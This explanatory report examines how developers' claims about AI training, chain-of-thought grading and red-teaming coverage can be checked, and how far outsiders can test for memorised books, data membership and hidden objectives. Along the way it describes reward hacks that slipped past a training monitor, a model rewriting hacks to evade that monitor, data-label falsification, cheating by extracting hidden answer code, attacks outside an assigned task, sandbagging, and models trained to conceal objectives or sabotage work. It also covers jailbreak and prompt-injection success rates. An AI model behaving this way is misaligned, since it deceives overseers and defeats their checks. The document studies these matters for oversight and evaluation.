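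A program can test whether the grader is using the reasoning, so nobody has to read 30,000 records looking for the smallest error. The program takes a random episode, changes only the reasoning, and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the grader is using the reasoning.

The automatic test can miss an exposure that rarely changes the score. Suppose the graders can see the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but it changes their score in only 1% of those. The test can then detect the exposure in 0.08% of all episodes, so 100 automatic checks would have about an 8% chance of finding it, and a developer would need roughly 3,700 for a 95% chance. A person reading the grader's input would still find it almost at once. Developers should do both, because reading shows what a grader could see and the automatic test shows whether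 it changed the score.

Choosing the samples well also saves a lot of work. A faulty scoring program will often expose the reasoning in every episode of its environment. In that case, reading one episode from each of 1,000 environments would find the fault even if that environment supplied only 0.01% of the training. The end of training has a particularly strong influence on the finished model, and Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated there, so it makes sense to take extra samples from that period.

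### Wording the claim honestly

"We do not train on the chain of thought" can mean that the company has a rule, or that it followed the rule in every episode. A developer knows its own rule, but it can never fully verify that it followed the rule every time. If it reads 100 random episodes and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident only that violations occurred in less than about 3% of all episodes.

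An honest claim therefore needs to state the policy, how the developer checked it, how small an error the check could have found, and every exception the developer knows of. A developer that had done the work could write:

"Our policy is that no reward may depend on the model's reasoning. For this model, we changed the reasoning in 30,000 episodes, chosen at random from the whole reinforcement-learning run, and scored them again. No score changed by more than the usual variation. This check had a 95% chance of finding an error that changed the score in one episode in 10,000. The one exception we know of is that, in an earlier stage, we selected some example transcripts with a filter that could read the reasoning."

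Anthropic's April statement gives both the policy and the exceptions. For a related claim, about reward hacking, Anthropic also reports how sensitive its check is. It tested its training monitor on a set of realistic hacks, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to have raised a severe alarm. Anthropic describes several hacks that the monitor missed, including one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. The company then let Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the alarm threshold. By contrast, Anthropic has not measured how well it screens environments before training, and acknowledges that the screening let some faulty ones through, so readers have less reason to trust that check.

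An accurate claim about grading does not rule out other ways that training could have affected the reasoning. Mythos Preview first learned to reason by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned the same way from models before them. Some of the first models in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes what looks like reasoning in its answers, which graders are supposed to see, and habits it learns there may carry over to the chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this kind of indirect pressure has done more than the accidents to make Claude models leave things out of their reasoning.

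If a developer says it did not grade a model's reasoning, users can infer that one known cause of concealment was absent or rare, but not that the model writes down everything that matters. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model does so.

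## Claims about how thoroughly a model was red-teamed

A model's written reasoning does not reveal every problem, so developers also attack the model and see what it does. A developer may then tell users that it "extensively red-teamed" the model before release. Users can rarely show that this is false, because almost any amount of testing could count as extensive. They would learn more if the developer described what share of the relevant uses, attacks, languages and model versions the testing covered.

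### Coverage has no single denominator

A developer can't express red-teaming coverage as one percentage, because nobody knows how much there is to test. Suppose a developer lists 50 kinds of harm, 40 languages, 20 methods of attack, five sets of tools and three lengths of conversation. That makes 600,000 combinations. If its testers make 10,000 attempts, each in a different combination, they cover 1.7% of the list. If the developer sorts languages only into English and others, the list shrinks to 30,000 combinations, and the same number of attempts could cover a third of it. Neither list includes the methods that attackers will invent after release. The developer therefore has to describe separately which harms, languages, attack methods, tools and conversation lengths it tested.

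OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks, depending on the category, but a bank can't use these scores to judge how well the model resists requests to help launder money. Refusal training may also work well in English but poorly in a language with few training examples, so a Tamil speaker learns little from "we tested in multiple languages" unless the developer names the languages.

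A per-attempt score doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools, tested the same weakness with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so persistence may not explain the entire gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. But a 0.21% chance of failure per attempt becomes about a 3% chance of at least one failure over 15 independent attempts.

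Attackers can also try more in a conversation than in a single message. OpenAI therefore uses attackers that read the model's answers and change tactics over several turns. It counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so readers can't interpret the score without knowing n. Tools give a model more ways to fail. For example, chat tests alone would not have revealed the problems that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had when operating a computer.

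Testers may attack a different version of a model from the one users get. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the product's classifiers, while Gray Swan tested a checkpoint with safeguards switched on. Settings can also differ. According to *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, OpenAI tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most use happens there, and capabilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores don't cover use at the highest setting.

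### What hours, testers and attempts measure

Developers often describe the size of a red-teaming effort instead of its coverage. The usual figures leave out a good deal:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | How long people or machines kept trying | Their skill, and whether they tried different things |
| Number of testers | How many people took part | How long each person worked and what they knew |
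| Number of attempts | How many chances the model had to fail | How difficult and how varied the attempts were |

OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. The figure covers only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power, so a rival that reports 400,000 hours may have tested its model less thoroughly.

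Describing what the testers could see is more informative. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could often read Astra's chain of thought and the company's safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't. Testers from four private companies could see at which stage the safeguards blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack must unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then considers how much it damages the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and the company added defences. OpenAI was right to report both sets of results, because the four companies' results alone would have misled readers.

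### What a clean result can rule out

A clean set of tests limits how common failures can be, just as a clean sample of documents limits how much unwanted data can remain. If each trial independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures if the product then received 100 million similar requests. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

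A test by Apollo Research, reported in OpenAI's Astra card, shows why small samples can mislead. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, and Astra falsified labels in none of them. That result is still compatible with a falsification rate of up to 0.015% in the same task.

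The calculation also assumes the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.

### Why red teaming breaks the rule

The 3/n rule applies to independent trials that resemble real use. Red-teamers deliberately look for unusual prompts and learn from each attempt, so their results can overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

A red team can make failures look far more common than they are, because it keeps the prompts that work. In OpenAI's high-risk biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had told the attacking models to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score was expected and does not represent ordinary use. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage, since the attackers had not adapted their prompts to it.

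A clean red-team result can also make failures look rarer than they are. Criminals may have more time than the testers, share methods with one another and need only one success. Testing 10,000 variations of one failed attack provides much less evidence than testing 10,000 different attacks. Repeating attacks that the developer has already used for training provides little evidence about how the model handles new ones.

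*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which automated red teaming finds where and how a model fails but can't establish how probable failure is. Without that probability, it is also hard to compare developers. In their proposal for NeurIPS papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that reported differences in attack success often come from how researchers measured it rather than from the quality of the attacks. They add that developers almost never publish their red-teaming protocols.

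### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. A prompt that gives a safe answer once may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

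The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability, Q, rises in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log Q shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log Q has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would have a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

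When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but too rough to support a precise promise. The method is also reliable only if the later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and attackers don't adapt, and a new kind of jailbreak violates both conditions.

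Eshra and colleagues estimate small probabilities in stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass a higher one, and so on for four stages, the final probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. This lets them concentrate on the worst cases at each stage and still estimate how rare those cases are. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviour they studied was excessively long and repetitive answers, and an algorithm generated their prompts. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often this behaviour happens in real use.

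OpenAI has tried to estimate real rates more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They then compared the rates of bad answers with those after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on. These prompts covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance.

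The simulated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 20. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate for this was 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates barely changed.

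A developer that cites such a forecast should state what traffic the forecast covers. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attachments, and used only conversations from people who allowed training on their data. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, since the chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

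### When the model recognises the test

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

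Some tests are easy for a model to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations looked much more like real ones.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, models covertly misbehaved more often when their reasoning about being tested was removed, and less often when such reasoning was added. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted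 unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. The difference could be because suspicion makes the model careful, or because the most obviously dangerous tasks also look the most like tests.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it sometimes attacked open-source projects outside its task. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly noticed errors in it. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. The institute did not yet know how far this explained the attacks.

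*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide which claims still hold despite this problem. It defines the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble real use. An average over both settings cannot reveal this difference. If the two settings count equally, a model that behaves well in every test and never in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

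In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the real rate is below 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, meaning that the model schemes 20 points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false, although the test seemed to support it. The claim "We found a jailbreak that works under these conditions" would still be true, because one success proves it. The claim "The model fails in less than 0.03% of real conversations" needs evidence that the model behaves the same way outside the test. For many red-team scenarios, nobody can gather that evidence, because the scenario exists only as a test.

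If a model always behaved well when it recognised a test, and it recognised 98.9% of 10,000 clean trials as tests, only the other 110 would be evidence about real use. The upper bound from the 3/n rule would then rise from 0.03% to about 2.7%. This case is deliberately pessimistic, because GPT-5.2 spotted tests when OpenAI asked it to look for them, and it may not have noticed them while working or changed its behaviour.

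*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Apollo, an outside evaluator, declined to assess the alignment of a model called Astra. Apollo found that Astra mentioned it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because these comments were so frequent and testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

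In OpenAI's simulation of coding work inside the company, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tried to account for test recognition by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test. The reduction was then about 57%, so openly stated suspicion does not explain Astra's better result, though unstated suspicion still might. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

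### How the definition of success changes the result

Even a test with plenty of data can give very different results depending on what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

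METR's estimate depends enormously on how it treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and still described its procedure accurately. Readers would not have known that another reasonable choice gave a result more than 20 times larger.

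METR was measuring ability, but red-teamers face the same kind of choice. If an attacker asks for a dangerous recipe and gets one with a crucial step wrong, graders may disagree about whether the attack succeeded. A developer that reports a success rate should publish the grading rule and, where the choice matters, the result under other reasonable rules.

### What an honest coverage statement includes

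The most detailed template for such a statement is the reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, so it needs some adaptation for red teaming. Developers who follow it report the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the grading and the uncertainty. They also report what result would have shown their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they decided this beforehand.

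*The Evaluation Differential* adds questions about excluded cases and about whether the model recognised the tests. Adapted to red teaming, a coverage statement should include:

- the harms, languages, tools and conversation lengths that testers tried, and the important ones they did not
- the model version and settings, the safeguards in use, and any changes before release
- who attacked the model, for how long, with how many attempts and with what access
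- what counted as a successful attack and how reliably the graders recognised one
- the failures that testers found and the results of testing again after any fixes
- the uncertainty in any failure rate, and how often the model appeared to recognise a test

Some of these details could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive material out of the public report, show it to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. Few developers would need to hide the list of languages or the number of attempts.

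OpenAI could replace "extensively red-teamed" with something like this, using only facts in its Astra card: "Four outside companies tested our safeguards and found no jailbreak that met our criteria. But in our own searches, we found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software exploits. We have added defences and are still testing them."

A developer with fuller records could write a more complete statement. The figures in this one are invented:

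"For four weeks, 40 people from two outside companies tried to get help with biological weapons and cyberattacks from the version we later released, with our product's filters on. They made 60,000 attempts in English, Spanish and Mandarin, in conversations of up to 50 messages, with web search available. They found 12 methods that worked. After we changed the filters, 11 of those methods failed in 500 further attempts each, but one still works occasionally. We did not test voice conversations or other languages. In 8% of attempts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. We also checked 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary conversations and found no harmful answers, so the rate of harmful answers in similar conversations is probably below 0.03%, if our graders missed nothing and the model behaves the same way in use. That figure does not apply to people trying to break the safeguards."

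## What outsiders can learn from the model alone

Nobody can confirm a coverage statement like this by using the model, because failed attacks leave no trace in its weights. Most process claims have the same problem, because much of what a developer did has no distinctive effect on how the model behaves. Someone with only the finished model can sometimes refute a claim about training data, and occasionally confirm one.

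| Developer's claim | Can the model alone confirm it? | Can the model alone refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained on this book." | Yes, if it reproduces long passages found nowhere else | No |
| "We left this book out." | No | Yes, if it reproduces long passages found nowhere else |
| "We trained the model to refuse these requests." | No, since refusals may have another cause | No, since the training may have failed |
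| "People agreed to our use of their data." | No | No |
| "No reward depended on the model's reasoning." | No | No |
| "Forty people attacked the model for four weeks." | No | No |

As *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out, nobody can learn from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it reported. A complaint from one of those people or workers is more likely to expose a false statement.

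### Text the model can reproduce

If a model writes out several hundred words of a novel that were not in its prompt, its weights must contain those words in some form. Researchers call this memorisation, and call getting the text out extraction. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for claiming extraction. Shorter matches may be common phrases or coincidences. Even a model that gave every token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), and text it has not memorised is usually much harder to predict than that.

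*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 14 models on 200 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this throughout the book, moving forward ten characters at a time. One of the models was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Counting passages with a probability of at least 1%, the researchers could extract 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from this model, but only 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

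Both books were in the training data. Someone who tested only *Sandman Slim* might have wrongly concluded that Meta had left it out. Extraction can therefore show that a text was in the training data, but not that it was left out.

To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama's training data ended. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, for example, the only extractable text was the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced four short parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, all of them famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible. An outsider therefore needs passages that appear nowhere else to refute a claim that a book was left out. Even with those, the outsider can't tell whether the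 developer got the text from a pirate library, a licensed copy or a fan's website.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they have safeguards meant to stop them from reproducing books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that still recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised much more of the book than the 4.0% it reproduced.

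Careless tests can also exaggerate memorisation. Cooper, who worked on both of these book studies, criticises the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counted matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts with detailed summaries that sometimes repeated the book's own phrases. Cooper accepts that the longest reproduced passages, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. But the paper had no control experiments to show how many of the short matches were coincidences. People considering lawsuits had already asked Cooper about using it as evidence.

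### How membership inference works

Models cannot reproduce most of their training documents, so researchers also look for fainter traces. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, described the basic test, which tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. For a language model, it usually works like this:

1. The tester calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to the document's tokens. Training on a document tends to raise this score.
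2. Some documents are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. The tester therefore subtracts the score from a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way but without the document.
3. The tester chooses a threshold and classes every document that scores above it as training data.
4. The tester runs the test on documents that were not in the training data. The share that it wrongly flags is the false-positive rate.

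The last step matters because a positive result means little if the test also flags many documents the model never saw. Suppose a share p of the documents under suspicion were in the training data, and the test flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest. Then:

share of flagged documents that were in the training data = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the best recent measurement of these rates in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by subject, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own model was trained on the same data in the same order apart from these substitutions, so it was a nearly perfect reference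 model, better than any that an outsider testing a commercial chatbot would have.

A single exposure did leave a trace. In 85% of the pairs that had one new document added once, that document's score rose more than its partner's. But the scores varied so much that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test caught only 3.8% of the added documents. With those rates, the formula gives these results:

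| Share of suspected documents that were in the training data | Share of flagged documents that were in the training data |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

If one suspected document in 500 was in the data, more than 99% of the accusations would therefore be false.

Some documents are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts. For scientific papers, it caught about 6% of those added once and 79% of those added eight times, though the 79% figure comes from only about 100 pairs. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

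Without a reference model, the tests were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC between about 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models for one of the strongest known tests. The test worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

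### Why a positive test is rarely proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders can't establish the false-positive rate of a test for whether a model was trained on particular data. Suppose a newspaper wants to prove that a company trained a model on one of its articles. It has to show that the model would have been very unlikely to test positive if it had been trained without that article. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the article, probably many times, but the newspaper doesn't know what else was in the data and couldn't afford the training anyway.

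Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find problems with each. One is to compare the article with articles published after the model's training data ended, but those discuss different events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Another is to use only articles from just before and just after the cutoff date. This makes the comparison fairer, but the developer may have copied the newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the articles tested would be in the data.

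The last substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about him. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novels.

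Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Training a model on some scientific papers raised the scores of others it never saw by an average of 0.042 per token. Including a paper in the training data raised its score by only another 0.023. A tester without well-matched comparison papers could easily mistake the first increase for evidence that a paper was in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues make an exception for canaries, which are random strings that an author plants in a text. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's web page. Later, it would compare the probability the model gives to that number with the probabilities of the other numbers it might have chosen. If the model never trained on the number, the true one is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so for N possible numbers:

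chance that the true number ranks in the top k ≤ k / N

With a billion possible numbers, the true one has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten million by luck. The newspaper needs no reference model, but it has to choose the number at random and plant it before the developer collects the data. Even a positive result would not show who copied the page. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the page wasn't used, because many developers strip out hidden code before training. Watermarks use a similar idea. The author slightly favours certain words according to a secret random key, then checks whether the model has picked up the pattern.

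Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof. They estimate its false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Extraction is therefore convincing when a short prompt produces a long, unusual passage, but not when it produces a common phrase that the prompt already nearly contains.

Testing a whole collection can also work when testing one document doesn't, because many weak traces add up. With their near-perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate. With an earlier public checkpoint as the reference, they needed 87. But when they compared 13 scientific papers the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.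 A large publisher has a better chance than a novelist with one book, but only if it has comparable texts that are definitely not in the data. If it uses unpublished articles, it faces the Harry Potter problem again.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Outsiders may also want to know whether training gave a model an objective that its developer has not disclosed. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have such an objective. The model favoured answers it had learned flawed graders would score highly, such as recipes with chocolate added where it did not belong, and it learned to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

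The teams with the training data could search it for anything suspicious, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Once they had trained it to hide its objective, its answers almost never revealed the objective under automated questioning, even when the questioner had been told what it was. Asking the original model to finish a sentence about "the assistant" had revealed something about the flawed graders in 11.4% of attempts, but this almost never worked on the new model. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

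Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent made a correct guess in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

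This tool did not need access to the model's internals. The tools that had access performed worse, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%. The agent sometimes neglected useful tools or failed to interpret their output, so a skilled person might do better with them. Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. The best tool succeeded 87% of the time on models that were taught their behaviour through written descriptions and given the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It helped little with models that were taught through example conversations and given the stronger kind.

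The agent also had advance information that there was a hidden behaviour to find, which an investigator of a commercial model would lack. Anthropic made a later test more realistic by mixing three models trained to commit sabotage with two harmless ones, so the auditor could also raise a false alarm. The sabotage models deleted data or damaged code when Anthropic used them internally but generally behaved normally elsewhere. A member of the public could therefore have used one for months without noticing anything wrong.

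The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and found no "silver bullet" for detecting it. Extra training worked well for removing the behaviour but less well for revealing it. Outside testers also often cannot train the model.

### Asking the model how it was trained

Models can describe some behaviours learned in training. In AuditBench, models with hidden behaviours often disclosed them when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to. But a model may describe its behaviour correctly and still be wrong about how it acquired it.

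In the replication of the 2025 experiment, for example, researchers asked their model why it gave probabilities as both percentages and odds. Before they trained it to hide its objective, the model said the habit came from biases in the graders used to train it. It was right that training had caused the habit. But it also said that many AI models shared the habit, and cited a "groundbreaking study" from the University of Oxford. The study was fictional and came from documents the researchers had written to train the model. After the concealment training, the model said that odds were simply a format it found helpful.

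A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no good way to tell which parts were true. A model has no log of its own training. It answers from learned patterns, and text about the model can shape those patterns as much as its actual training can. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing their behaviour admitted that behaviour more readily than models that had learned it from examples. AuditBench also instructed all 56 models to call themselves PRISM-4 and say they came from Nexus Research, a company that does not exist.

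However, a model can sometimes reveal a real training document. In late November 2025, researcher Richard Weiss prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write a long text about the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. He got nearly the same text over many attempts, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up each time. A few days later, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including by supervised learning (training on example text). She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were fairly faithful. Anthropic published a later version of the document as Claude's constitution in January 2026.

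Weiss's repeated attempts were good evidence that the model had memorised something, but they could not show who had written the text, at what stage Anthropic had used it, or whether it was still current. People needed Askell's statement to learn those things. If a developer says nothing, the best a user can do is ask in several fresh conversations and look for long passages that stay the same, because a plausible story that changes each time is very weak evidence.

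### Whether behavioural tests can verify what governments ask for

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argued that governments increasingly expect evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide. They examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access needed to check each one's claims with the access that independent testers usually get. In all 21 cases, testers lacked the access to check at least one kind of claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests for AI systems, came closest to being fully checkable, because it mostly covers properties that outsiders can measure, such as bias and robustness. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

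They find the largest gap for hidden objectives, which a clean test record cannot rule out. Their remedy is a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier examines the model's internals on secure computers. The developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier would then try to reproduce three kinds of evidence:

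- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can tell which prompts should lead to a refusal. Its AUC has to be at least 0.95.
- Changing the activity of certain components makes the model refuse much less often, which suggests that those components help cause refusals.
- Comparing the model before and after safety training shows that the relevant internal pattern appeared during that training.

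The verifier would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the evidence. Comparing the model before and after training would also help check the process claim "we trained the model to refuse", which nobody can check from the model's refusals alone.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that aviation and medicine already rely on careful testing and safety cases. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI fails. They also consider the objection that developers could prevent harm by restricting what a model can do, whatever its objectives. They agree that this is useful but point out that it does not show what those objectives are.

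They think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile. A probe can give the right answers by detecting something irrelevant, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make such mistakes less likely. AuditBench supports this objection somewhat, because tools for examining the models' internals did worse than the best prompting tool. But its agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, which is harder than checking a specific claim.

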